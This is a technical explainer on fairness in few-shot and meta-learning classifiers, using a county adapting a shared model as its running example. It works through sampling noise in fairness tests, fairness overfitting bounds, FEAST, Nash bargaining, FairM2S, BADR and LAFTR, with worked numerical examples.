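If the model rejects 90% of the population, even rejecting all ten members of a group is not enough to reveal unfairness. The group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

Ten people can reveal extreme unfairness, but not reliably. If a model rejects half of the population but 80% of one group, the chance of nine or more rejections among ten people from that group is only 38%. A test that requires nine rejections would therefore usually miss the 30-point gap, so finding no violation does not show that a county's model is fair.

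The test prevents some false alarms. Ferrara and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 random splits of the COMPAS dataset of Florida defendants. For one small group, defined by a combination of race, age and sex, a fixed threshold of 10 points signalled a violation in about half of the splits, while their test found none. On the Adult dataset, the test also detected a gap below 10 points in a group large enough to rule out chance.

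*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) takes a similar approach, with confidence intervals that widen as the sample shrinks. A county can use these tools to see how little it knows about its model's fairness, but fair fine-tuning reduces whatever gap appears in the sample, including the part due to noise.

### Fairness overfitting

Suppose the shared model accepts half of each group overall, but in the county's sample it accepts seven of ten people in group 1 and five of ten in group 0. A strong penalty could close the measured gap by lowering group 1's acceptance rate by 20 points. The model would then accept about 30% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 among new people, even though the rates in the training sample are equal. If fine-tuning always cancelled the measured gap, the adapted model's true gap would average 18 points, the same as the noise. A single small gradient step would close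 only part of the measured gap, so it would do less damage but also correct less of any real gap.

*Fairness overfitting* occurs when a model meets a fairness constraint on its training examples but violates it on new ones. Laakom and colleagues measure it as the expected fairness gap on a new sample of the same size minus the gap on the training sample. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, once without a fairness penalty and once with each of three penalties for demographic parity. All four methods showed fairness overfitting, especially with little data. Some penalties reduced it slightly, while others made it worse, in some cases doubling it.

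#### How group balance enters the bound

Laakom and colleagues bound this overfitting using the *mutual information* I between the trained weights and the training examples' features and groups. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here the unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats. With fixed group sizes n₀ and n₁, and n examples in total, the simplest version of their bound for demographic parity is

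$$\text{overfitting} \le \left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{n\,I}{2}}$$

Two things make the bound smaller. The model can depend less on the particular examples it saw, or the groups can be more equal in size. If I is one nat, the formula gives these values, where 1 is a gap of 100 points:

| | Equal groups | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 examples | 0.09 | 0.24 |

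With ten examples, the bound guarantees almost nothing. For equal groups, it reaches 100 percentage points when the weights contain 2.4 nats of information about the sample, which is less than the information in four coin flips. For equalized odds, the bound depends on how many examples are in the smallest of the four combinations of group and label, and a sample of ten often has none.

The weights of a neural network can carry a lot of information about the data without causing much overfitting, so Laakom and colleagues derived tighter bounds from the model's behaviour. They pair people up and flip a coin for each pair to decide who goes into the training set and who into the test set. If you can't learn anything about the coin flips from the difference between the two sets' fairness gaps, the model hasn't overfitted. On COMPAS, the tightest of these bounds rose and fell almost in proportion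 to the measured overfitting.

The role of group sizes suggested a simple remedy, which is to draw half of each training batch from each group. The table shows the gap on COMPAS test data in percentage points, without and with this balancing, for gender as the sensitive attribute:

| Penalty | 250 training examples | 2,500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 → 4.2 | 2.6 → 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 → 5.9 | 9.8 → 0.8 |
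| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 → 10.6 | 13.6 → 12.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but less overfitting probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Without balancing, the gap under HSIC was about as large with 2,500 examples as with 250, whereas overfitting should shrink as data increase. Balanced batches may make the penalty work better during training. They also repeat defendants from the smaller group without adding new ones, so they give the model no information about the rest of that group, and the bound depends on how many different people the group contains. For the two penalties that improved most, the improvement was much larger with 2,500 examples, and even 250 is 25 times the size of a ten-person support set.

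#### Using the same examples to train and to check

A more recent bound separates the noise in the sample from the effect of training on it. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, consider two groups that make up known shares p₀ and p₁ of the population. Let κ be a limit on the mutual information between the model and the features and groups of the n examples. They prove that

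$$E\,\big|\text{true gap} - \text{measured gap}\big| \le \left(\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\log 2}{2n}}$$

A shared model trained only on other counties does not depend on the local sample, so κ is zero. Even then, guaranteeing an average error of at most 5 points takes about 2,200 examples if the groups are equal in size and 17,000 if one group makes up 10% of the population. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. For a fair model that accepts half of each group, the formula for sampling noise gives only about 250 and 700. By either calculation, a county would need far more than ten examples.

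κ can increase each time the county uses its sample to change the model, and Zamani and colleagues show that the information from successive updates adds up. κ also increases if the county only chooses between finished models. Choosing one of five models, each with a different penalty weight γ, adds at most log 5, or 1.6 nats, which multiplies the bound by 1.8. It is therefore risky to tune the balance between accuracy and fairness on the same K examples that adapt the model, which is how Slack and colleagues intended K-shot fairness to be used. The measured gap is most trustworthy for a model that the local examples did not help to train or select, but ten examples are too few to keep some back for checking.

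### Borrowing examples from earlier tasks

If ten examples are too few, a method can add examples from other tasks. Wang and colleagues' FEAST does this by giving each new task an *auxiliary set*, a small set of labelled examples from one of the training tasks. The difficulty is choosing a set that moves the model in the right direction.

FEAST keeps a queue of candidate sets. Each is the support set of an earlier training task, stored with the gradient of its loss plus fairness penalty, which records how that task would have changed the weights. For a new task with support set S, FEAST then works as follows:

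1. A second network, the generator, reads S and predicts the task's gradient.
2. FEAST selects the candidate set A whose stored gradient is closest to this prediction.
3. The model takes several gradient steps on a loss that combines S and A.
4. During training, the outer loop updates the shared weights using the query set, and the generator learns to predict the gradient calculated from S more accurately.
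5. Also during training, S joins the queue and the oldest candidate leaves it, because its gradient came from weights that have since changed.

The loss in the third step is

$$L_{FA} = L_R(S) + \gamma\big(L_R(A) + L_{MI}\big)$$

where L_R is the classification loss plus the fairness penalty. In FEAST, γ sets the influence of the borrowed examples, and a separate weight controls the fairness penalty.

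#### Tying the borrowed people to the local ones

The last term, L_MI, is meant to increase the mutual information between S and A. It works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the network represents each person. For each borrowed person j, FEAST looks only at local people from the same group. It gives each local person i a weight proportional to the probability that the model assigns i to j's label:

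$$w_{ij} = \frac{p_i(y_j)}{\sum_{k \in S,\; a_k = a_j} p_k(y_j)}$$

The loss is then lower when the model places i closer to j than to the other borrowed people from that group. Suppose the borrowed person is a woman with a positive label, and the support set has two women whose predicted probabilities of being positive are 0.8 and 0.2. These probabilities become the weights, so the loss mostly pulls the first woman toward the borrowed one. This is meant to carry fairness adjustments learned from the borrowed woman over to similar women in the new task.

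If the support set contains no women, the sum for each borrowed woman is empty, so L_MI has no effect on them. The fairness penalty on A still applies, but during fine-tuning the adapted model learns about women only from another task.

#### How the choice is made

Wang and colleagues use a generator because the gradient from a small, unbalanced support set may point in the wrong direction, but they train the generator to reproduce that gradient. The generator could still help because, in the published formula, it receives the examples' embeddings but not their labels. Its best prediction is therefore the gradient averaged over the labels that people with those embeddings tend to have, which should remove some of the random variation in a small sample.

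FEAST's matching step also depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, because it uses Euclidean distance. Suppose the predicted gradient is (1, 0). A candidate with gradient (3, 0) points the same way but is 2 units away, while one with gradient (0, 1) points at a right angle but is only about 1.4 units away, so FEAST would choose the second. Comparing the angles between gradients would avoid this.

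#### Results at 5 and 10 shots

Wang and colleagues tested FEAST on Adult, Communities and Crime, and Bank Marketing, using 500 test tasks and ten repetitions. The support sets had 10 or 20 examples. Both fairness gaps compare average scores, and the equalized-odds gap can be as large as 2 because it adds two differences.

| | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
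| Adult, 5 shots | 0.258 | 0.355 | 82.0% |
| Adult, 10 shots | 0.235 | 0.256 | 86.1% |
| Crime, 5 shots | 0.203 | 0.309 | 73.9% |
| Crime, 10 shots | 0.164 | 0.217 | 79.7% |
| Bank, 5 shots | 0.190 | 0.524 | 58.3% |
| Bank, 10 shots | 0.154 | 0.414 | 64.1% |

FEAST had the smallest value for both gaps among the eight methods compared in every row, and its accuracy was within 2.5 points of the best. Its advantage was largest on Communities and Crime, where each task has few examples and borrowing should therefore help most. On Adult, its lead in demographic parity was less than one point. The remaining gaps are still large, between 15 and 26 points for demographic parity, although sampling noise in the query sets probably accounts for some of this.

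Wang and colleagues also tested FEAST in the 5-shot setting without the mutual-information loss, with a randomly chosen auxiliary set, and with both changes. The full method was the fairest on all three datasets, and making both changes greatly increased unfairness. Removing the mutual-information loss did the most damage on Communities and Crime. These comparisons support both components, but they don't test borrowing itself, because all three versions still use auxiliary sets. The best evidence for borrowing comes from varying γ on Adult and on Communities and Crime. A value around 0.5 generally gave fairer results than smaller values, which give the borrowed examples almost no weight, or larger ones, which give them far more weight than the local examples.

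On Adult, very small auxiliary sets made the results less fair, but enlarging them beyond a certain size brought no further improvement. The best size was larger with 10 shots than with 5.

Other researchers' results for FEAST are mixed. Shelke and colleagues compared it with plain MAML on their three sets of stress recordings, using one, three and five examples per class. FEAST had a smaller gap between the groups' true positive rates in eight of the nine comparisons, but the ratio between their positive prediction rates was further from parity in six. On StressID, FEAST was also 4 to 11 points less accurate. The results varied so much between runs that in five of the nine settings the standard deviation of FEAST's true-positive gap was larger than the gap itself.

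### When borrowed data mislead

Even a perfectly matched auxiliary set adds limited information. Suppose a county has five people from each of two groups and borrows five more per group from a county with the same population and the same true gap. If the model is fair, the average gap produced by chance falls from 25 to 18 points. If the examples are instead drawn at random and one group makes up 10% of both populations, the chance of having nobody from that group falls from 35% to 12%. The shared model is probably the more important source of knowledge about fairness, since training has adjusted it on many tasks before the new county appears.

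If the two counties differ, the borrowed data also introduce an error that more borrowing doesn't remove. Wang and colleagues warn that borrowed data may shift the model in the wrong direction and make it less fair after adaptation. For example, if a county's model accepts too few women and the county borrows data from one whose model accepts too many, the adjustment could lower women's acceptance rate further.

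A simple calculation shows when borrowing is worth the risk. Suppose a county estimates its gap by averaging its own measurement with one from another county that has the same number of people. Let σ be the standard deviation of each measurement and d the difference between the two true gaps. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{local data only: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{average of both: } \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

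Averaging is better if d is less than √2 σ. For acceptance rates near 50%, this gives the following limits:

| People per group in each county | Borrowing helps if the true gaps differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 points |
| 10 | 32 points |
| 100 | 10 points |

So a county with very few examples can benefit from quite different neighbours, while a county with hundreds should be much more selective. FEAST combines gradients instead of averaging measured gaps, but the same tradeoff between noise and mismatch applies.

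The county can't easily check which side of the limit it is on, because the noise in the comparison is as large as the mismatch it needs to detect. With ten people per group, the difference between two measured gaps has a standard deviation of √2 σ, exactly the size of difference at which borrowing stops helping. The check is impossible if one group is missing from the local sample, because a neighbouring county may match well on the group that is present and differ completely on the one that isn't. Then only outside knowledge, such as population statistics or similar laws and policing, can justify the choice of neighbour.

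## What happens when groups pull the shared model in different directions?

More data, borrowed or local, can't remove another difficulty, which is that two groups may need opposite changes to the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of two groups' losses on the query set are g₁ = (4, 3) and g₂ = (−1, 0). An outer update that lowers the average loss moves the weights against the average gradient, (1.5, 1.5). For a small step, each group's loss falls in proportion to the *inner product* of its own gradient with this average, which is the sum of the products of matching entries:

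$$g_1 \cdot (1.5, 1.5) = 10.5, \qquad g_2 \cdot (1.5, 1.5) = -1.5$$

With a step size of 0.1, group 1's loss falls by 1.05 and group 2's loss rises by 0.15. The average loss falls by 0.45, so the update appears to improve the model.

*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a conflict as a negative inner product between a group's gradient and the combined update. *Gradient conflict* often means instead a negative inner product between the two groups' own gradients (here −4), which doesn't by itself make averaging harmful. If g₂ were (−5, 0), this inner product would still be negative, but the average gradient would be (−0.5, 1.5) and both losses would fall equally. In the first example, group 2's loss rises because its gradient is one-fifth as long as group 1's.

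### Learning weights for training examples

Zeng and colleagues study this problem in a branch of fairness meta-learning that works within one task instead of adapting to new ones. The method learns a weight for each training example, so that a model trained with those weights does well on a small validation set balanced by group and label. A county with thousands of cases could use this approach, but ten cases would be too few. One advantage is that only the people in the validation set need a recorded sensitive attribute.

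For m groups, the objective has two levels:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k L_k^{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, $L_k^{\text{val}}$ is group k's average validation loss, and the numbers β determine how the groups' losses combine.

Retraining the model for every possible w would take far too long. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use a shortcut. For each batch, they start all weights at zero and calculate how the validation loss after one training step would respond to a small increase in each weight. This gives

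$$w_i \propto \max\big(0,\; \nabla L^{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i\big)$$

If the validation gradient is (1, 1), a training example with gradient (2, 1) gets a weight proportional to 3, while one with gradient (−1, 0) gets a weight of zero, because learning from it would raise the validation loss. Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues designed the method for rare classes and wrong labels, not for fairness between groups.

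### Three ways to combine the groups

Suppose three groups have validation losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Zeng and colleagues compare three rules for β:

| Rule | β | What it minimises | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| LtR (Ren and colleagues' method) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Average loss | 0.6 |
| FORML | 1, 0, −1 | Largest minus smallest loss | 0.6 |
| Meta-gDRO | 1, 0, 0 | Largest loss | 0.9 |

Each rule can cause conflicts. In LtR, a group with a long gradient can outweigh the others, as in the first example. Meta-gDRO counts only the worst-off group, so the groups can alternate as the worst-off. FORML subtracts the best-off group's loss, so making that group's predictions worse improves the objective. The objective would be zero, its best value, even if all three losses were 0.9.

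*FORML* (Yan, Seto and Apostoloff, 2022) introduced the rule that minimises the difference between the largest and smallest losses, along with a version that uses average differences. The original algorithm keeps one weight per example throughout training instead of resetting the weights for each batch. In a network trained to predict whether celebrity photographs were labelled "attractive", FORML reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 24.9 to 22.3 points, with almost no change in accuracy. The standard error of each figure was about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the reduction. *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (2025) also uses learned example weights to make face classifiers fairer.

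Zeng and colleagues found that in most training epochs (passes through the data), fewer than 3% of the combined updates agreed with every group's gradient. On the Bank Marketing dataset, the share was 60% under the LtR rule and zero under the FORML rule.

### Nash bargaining between groups

Zeng and colleagues treat each update as a bargain between the groups. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* to combine the gradients of different prediction tasks. Group i's *utility* from a proposed update direction x is the inner product gᵢ·x, which measures how fast the group's loss would fall. If the groups can't agree, the model stays unchanged and every utility is zero. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the direction of limited length that gives every group a positive utility and maximises the product of these utilities.

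In this method, gᵢ is the gradient of group i's validation loss with respect to the example weights. The solution is x = α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, where the positive numbers α satisfy

$$G^\top G\,\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

G is the matrix with the groups' gradients as columns, and 1/α means the reciprocal of each entry. For the gradients (4, 3) and (−1, 0), the equations are

$$25\alpha_1 - 4\alpha_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha_1}, \qquad -4\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha_2}$$

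Multiplying the first equation by α₁ and the second by α₂, then subtracting, gives 25α₁² = α₂², so α₂ = 5α₁. Substituting this into the first equation gives 5α₁² = 1, so α₁ = 0.447 and α₂ = 2.236. The update direction is therefore (−0.447, 1.342). Its inner products with the two gradients are 2.236 and 0.447, both positive. A step of the same length as before lowers group 1's loss by 0.34 and group 2's by 0.07. But the average loss falls by only 0.20, less than half as much as before.

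With two groups, the solution scales both gradients to the same length and goes halfway between them. A group with a short gradient therefore has as much influence as one with a long gradient. This protects a group that averaging would ignore, but it can also amplify noise. If g₂ were (−0.01, 0), perhaps only because of who happened to be in the validation set, the update would still have the same direction.

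#### Two stages

The Nash solution moves the shared model towards the *Pareto front*, the set of models for which no group's loss can fall without another's rising. It doesn't use any fairness measure, so the point it reaches on the front may not be fair. In a simulation with two groups and six starting points, models trained with bargaining throughout tended to get stuck on the front before the groups' losses were equal.

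Zeng and colleagues therefore use bargaining only in the first stage, for 15 of 50 epochs in their main experiments. They use the chosen rule, such as FORML, in the second stage and for any first-stage batch in which bargaining fails.

#### What the guarantee requires

Under certain conditions, a bargained step on the example weights raises no group's validation loss:

- Some direction must lower every group's loss.
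- The gradients must be bounded, and they must not change too quickly as the weights change. A constant C limits how quickly.
- The step size must be at most 2/(C m αⱼ) for every group j.

In the two-group example with C = 1, the largest allowed step size is 0.45. If group 2's gradient were a hundred times shorter, α₂ would be a hundred times larger and the limit would fall to 0.0045.

The guarantee does not cover the whole algorithm, which then replaces any negative weights on training examples with zero. Suppose the two entries in the example correspond to two training examples whose weights start at zero. The bargained step would change the weights in the direction (0.447, −1.342). Replacing the negative weight with zero leaves only the first training example, and training on it raises group 1's loss. For the model's own weights, Zeng and colleagues prove only that the combined validation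 loss doesn't rise, again if the step is small enough, so one group's loss can still increase.

### Where bargaining helped and where it failed

Zeng and colleagues measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell below shows the result without and then with the bargaining stage, averaged over five runs, for the quantity that the rule is meant to improve:

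| Dataset (groups) | LtR: overall AUC | FORML: largest AUC gap between groups | Meta-gDRO: worst group's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.830 → 0.830 | 0.075 → 0.031 | 0.809 → 0.814 |
| Adult (race) | 0.803 → 0.805 | 0.290 → 0.134 | 0.694 → 0.703 |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 0.724 → 0.728 | 0.039 → 0.029 | 0.649 → 0.683 |
| Credit Default (sex) | 0.630 → 0.616 | 0.017 → 0.033 | 0.674 → 0.650 |
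| Communities and Crime (race) | 0.679 → 0.700 | 0.107 → 0.136 | 0.629 → 0.629 |
| Titanic (sex) | 0.967 → 0.978 | 0.033 → 0.011 | 0.944 → 0.956 |

FORML gained the most from bargaining. On Bank Marketing, its overall AUC also rose from 0.706 to 0.779, although the 95% intervals overlap, and the share of updates aligned with both groups rose from zero to 77%. The AUC's margin of error shrank from 0.101 to 0.027, so bargaining may have made training more reliable. LtR hardly changed on Adult or Bank Marketing. Bargaining seems most useful when the rule itself creates conflicts between groups.

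A method can have a smaller gap than FORML and still have a larger one than ordinary training. On Bank Marketing, a model trained without reweighting had a gap of only 0.013, smaller than that of FORML with bargaining. But both age groups had a higher AUC with bargaining, and the worst group's AUC was 0.764, compared with 0.691 without reweighting.

Equal AUCs also don't imply equalized odds. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% in one group, and rates of 70% and 10% in the other. The AUC of those predictions is 0.8 in both groups, but both rates differ by 20 percentage points between the groups.

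Bargaining worsened all three target measures on Credit Default. On Communities and Crime, it raised LtR's overall AUC but widened FORML's gap, and the worst group's AUC under FORML stayed at 0.5. Zeng and colleagues blame validation sets whose features contain little information about the labels. On Communities and Crime, they also point to frequent bargaining failures and to a training set in which one group has only positive labels. That dataset's validation set has four communities, one for each combination of group and label, so gradients calculated from it are very noisy.

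Zeng and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction in disparity of up to 67%, matches FORML's result on the Titanic data, where the test set has 18 men and 18 women. The figures are consistent with an AUC calculated from yes-or-no predictions, which equals accuracy on this balanced test set. If AUC was calculated this way, the numbers of correct predictions for men and women differed in three of the five runs without bargaining and in one of the five with it, each time by a single prediction.

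#### Is conflict the right target?

Research on training one model for several prediction tasks gives reasons for doubt. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradients during training and found that their frequency did not correlate well with performance. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes several studies in which fixed, well-tuned task weights did as well as specialised optimisers. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) adds that methods for resolving conflicts, including Navon and colleagues', can harm performance. LtR's small gains on the larger datasets fit this pattern, since LtR is a fixed average.

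Nash's solution is also only one of several ways to settle a bargain. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that minimising the worst group's loss corresponds to another bargaining solution, and they propose a third. Each group receives some share of its possible improvement, and their rule makes the smallest share as large as possible. They illustrate it by predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's own best model gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than predicting the average income would have. Han and colleagues' rule gave both groups 57%.

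### FairM2S brings conflict resolution to few-shot adaptation

Shelke and colleagues combine a fairness penalty with conflict resolution in FairM2S, their stress detector. It follows MAML's two loops, but every task consists of people drawn from the same set of recordings, so FairM2S adapts to new people from the same population. The inner loop minimises the sum of the classification loss, the equalized-odds penalty, and two terms that keep the classes apart and discourage overconfident predictions.

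The outer loop calculates separate gradients for men and women, g₁ and g₂, on the query set. A small second network, trained to suppress unfair updates, multiplies each entry of the overall gradient by a number between −1 and 1. FairM2S then removes the part of the result g that lies along the difference d = g₁ − g₂:

$$g_{\text{fair}} = g - \frac{g \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

This resembles the projection in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which changes gradients only when they conflict. FairM2S projects every time.

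For the gradients (4, 3) and (−1, 0), the difference d is (5, 3). Without the second network, the projection changes the average (1.5, 1.5) to (−0.26, 0.44), whose inner product with each group's gradient is 0.26. A step of the same length as in the earlier examples lowers each group's loss by 0.11. The two inner products are always equal because the projection makes g_fair perpendicular to d, the difference between g₁ and g₂. For small steps, the projection therefore neither increases nor reduces the difference in loss between the groups. Any reduction has to come from elsewhere, such as the penalty in the inner loop. Shelke and colleagues' stated objective also includes the penalty on the query set, but their outer-loop formulas use plain cross-entropy for the query loss.

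The second network can also undo the benefit, and nothing in the formula prevents this. If the network multiplied the two entries of the average gradient by 0.5 and −0.5, the projected step would raise both groups' losses by the same amount.

#### Results on stress recordings

The table shows accuracy and then the gap in true positive rates between men and women, after adaptation to one example per class. "Nash" is Shelke and colleagues' few-shot version of Zeng and colleagues' method. The third column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label in the full dataset.

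| Dataset | Participants | Same answer for everyone | MAML | Nash | FairM2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVSD | 128 (34 women) | 51.6% | 54.4% / 0.129 | 52.8% / 0.138 | 61.5% / 0.060 |
| StressID | 53 (13 women) | 69.8% | 66.2% / 0.192 | 53.7% / 0.008 | 78.1% / 0.062 |
| AVD | 101 (35 women) | 54.5% | 60.0% / 0.180 | 51.4% / 0.100 | 64.3% / 0.000 |

FairM2S is the most accurate of the three methods on every dataset. On StressID, Nash bargaining has a tiny fairness gap, but it is far less accurate than labeling everyone as stressed, which would have no gap. FairM2S reaches 78.1% accuracy, 8 points higher than labeling everyone as stressed.

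These tests are very small. Shelke and colleagues state that they ran each configuration five times, and the other methods' accuracies on StressID are all consistent with five runs of 16 test participants each. FairM2S's 78.1% is not, but it matches the average of two runs with 12 and 13 correct answers. With 16 participants, one more correct answer raises a run's accuracy by about 6 points.

Shelke and colleagues also removed one component at a time, using five examples per class. Removing the equalized-odds penalty or the second network widened the fairness gaps most. They conclude that the projection also helps, although its effect was smaller.

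### BADR chooses weights for whole groups

Fairness penalties can leave every group worse off than necessary. Suppose a model has one weight θ. Group A's loss is ½θ², group B's is ½(θ − 10)², and the fairness gap is |θ + 2| points. The Pareto front runs from θ = 0 to θ = 10. A very strong penalty moves the model to θ = −2, where the gap is zero but the losses are 2 for A and 72 for B. Both losses are lower at θ = 0, where they are 0 and 50.

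Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, found this problem in real data. They trained classifiers to predict employment from US census survey data, with a penalty for treating similar men and women differently. As they strengthened the penalty, the models moved well away from the Pareto front. Their alternative, BADR, learns one weight λ for each group instead of one for each example:

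$$\min_{\lambda}\; \text{Fair}(\theta_\lambda) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{a} \lambda_a F_a(\theta)$$

Fₐ is group a's loss, Fair is any smooth measure of unfairness, and the weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. If the group losses are strongly convex, every choice of λ gives a *Pareto-efficient* model, meaning one on the Pareto front. BADR searches these models for the fairest one. In the one-weight example, it would put all the λ weight on group A and stop at θ = 0, leaving a gap of 2 points, so a county that must reach parity could not use the result.

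Tanji and colleagues compared BADR with four other ways of weighting groups, including equal weights and minimising the worst group's loss. They again measured unfairness by whether similar people receive similar predictions. On 102 classification datasets from the census surveys, BADR's average unfairness on test data was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for the others. Accuracy was about 76% for every method. On four regression datasets, where the measure was demographic parity, BADR's average unfairness was 0.87, compared with 1.02 to 1.10 for the others.

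These models were all linear, and Tanji and colleagues trained them separately on each dataset, without a shared starting point or few-shot adaptation. The efficiency guarantee does not extend to ordinary neural networks, because their losses are not convex. BADR also needs the sensitive attribute for all the training data, whereas the methods that weight individual examples need it only for the validation set.

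## Does fairness survive fine-tuning?

The few-shot methods described so far adapt a model in a fixed way, often with only a few small steps, and measure fairness straight afterwards. A county may do something else. It may train for longer, or drop the fairness penalty because it has no record of defendants' race. It may also take only the inner layers of someone else's model and train its own output layer on top. Whether the model stays fair depends on which weights change and what the county minimises:

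| What the county trains | What it minimises | What could keep the model fair |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Loss plus fairness penalty | The penalty, as far as the local data allow |
| All weights | Loss only | Only staying close to a fair starting point |
| A new output layer, with all other layers frozen | Loss only | Frozen layers that contain little information about the group |

Fair-MAML, PDFM and FairM2S keep a fairness term during adaptation, so their published results don't show what happens when a county drops it. Keeping the term also has a weakness, because ten examples give a very noisy estimate of the gap between groups it is meant to close.

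### How fast a fair starting point wears off

Suppose a model has one weight θ and its fairness gap is 10|θ − 1| percentage points, so it is perfectly fair at θ = 1. The county's loss is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3, where the gap is 20 points. With a step size of 0.25, each step on the loss alone removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 3. After k steps from the fair starting point,

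$$\theta_k = 3 - 2 \times 0.75^k$$

The table compares this with fine-tuning that adds the penalty ½(θ − 1)² to the loss:

| Steps | θ, loss only | Gap | θ, with penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 points | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 1 | 1.50 | 5.0 | 1.50 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 8.8 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 15.3 | 1.97 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 18.9 | 2.00 | 10.0 |

Ten steps on the loss alone bring back almost the whole gap. With the penalty, θ settles at 2 however long training continues, and a penalty three times as strong would hold it at 1.5. But a squared penalty has zero gradient at parity, so it doesn't change the first step from a perfectly fair model. A county that takes only that one step therefore gets no protection from the penalty.

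A fair starting point helps only while adaptation is short or restrained. Fair-MAML's single step of 0.01 would move θ to 1.02 here, and ten such steps would move it to 1.19, where the gap is 1.9 points. But a model that hardly changes also learns little from the county's cases.

MAML optimizes the model's performance after the number of fine-tuning steps used in training, so fairness may not last if fine-tuning runs longer. In the earlier one-weight example with the penalty only in the outer loop, training found a starting weight of 7.78, and one accuracy-only step moved it to the intended compromise of 8. Ten such steps from the same start would move it to 9.23, most of the way to the unfair optimum of 10.

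A county without data on race could penalise the distance from its starting weights. In the table, this would give the same results as the fairness penalty, because the starting weight is also the fair one. It requires no estimate of the local gap, but it preserves any unfairness the starting model has in that county.

### Why freezing the inner layers might help

The inner layers of a neural network form an *encoder*, which turns each person's features into a list of numbers called the *representation*. The output layer, or *head*, turns that list into a prediction. If representations have the same distribution in both groups, every head will give both groups the same acceptance rate, even one trained only for accuracy. The county could then freeze the encoder and train any head on top of it.

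Penalizing unfair predictions during training doesn't ensure that predictions stay fair when the encoder is given a new head. Suppose the encoder represents each person by two numbers. The first has the same distribution in both groups, and the second is the person's group label, 0 or 1. A head that uses only the first number satisfies demographic parity, so the penalty is zero. If the second number helps predict the outcome, a new head may use it, and the groups' acceptance rates can then differ by up to 100 percentage points.

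In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) designed LAFTR, which Slack and colleagues compared with Fair-MAML, to hide each person's group from an *adversary*, a second network that sees the representation itself. The encoder also learns to preserve useful information, by helping a head to predict the label, a decoder to reconstruct the original features, or both. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

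$$P(\text{guess } 0 \mid A = 0) + P(\text{guess } 1 \mid A = 1) - 1$$

The score is 0 for random guessing and 1 if every guess is right. No head's demographic-parity gap can exceed the best possible adversary's score. Any head that accepts group 1 more often than group 0 defines an adversary that guesses "group 1" when the head accepts someone and "group 0" otherwise. This adversary's score equals the head's gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high.

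Here is an example with a representation that takes only three values:

| Representation | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

The best adversary guesses "group 1" for people with the value "high" and "group 0" for everyone else. It correctly identifies 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its score is 0.2. No head can have a gap of more than 20 points on these people. A head that accepts only "high" reaches that limit, while one that accepts "low" and "high" has no gap.

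The guarantee holds only if the score comes from the best possible adversary and the people the model is applied to have the same distribution of representations as those in the calculation. Training produces only the best adversary that gradient descent finds, which may not be the best possible one. In a similar bound for equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the bound covers heads judged against that label, not a new one.

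#### LAFTR on ten new tasks

Madras and colleagues tested transfer to new labels on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was older than 70. They trained the encoder with the equalized-odds adversary, using an index of the risk of death as the label. They then froze the encoder and trained ten new heads for accuracy alone, each predicting whether a patient had claimed for a particular condition. The table shows the average equalized-odds gap across the ten conditions, where the maximum possible gap is again 2.

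| Source of the representation | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None (new network trained on the original features) | 0.261 |
| Ordinary network | 0.244 |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 |
| Network with an adversary that sees only predictions and labels | 0.249 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 |

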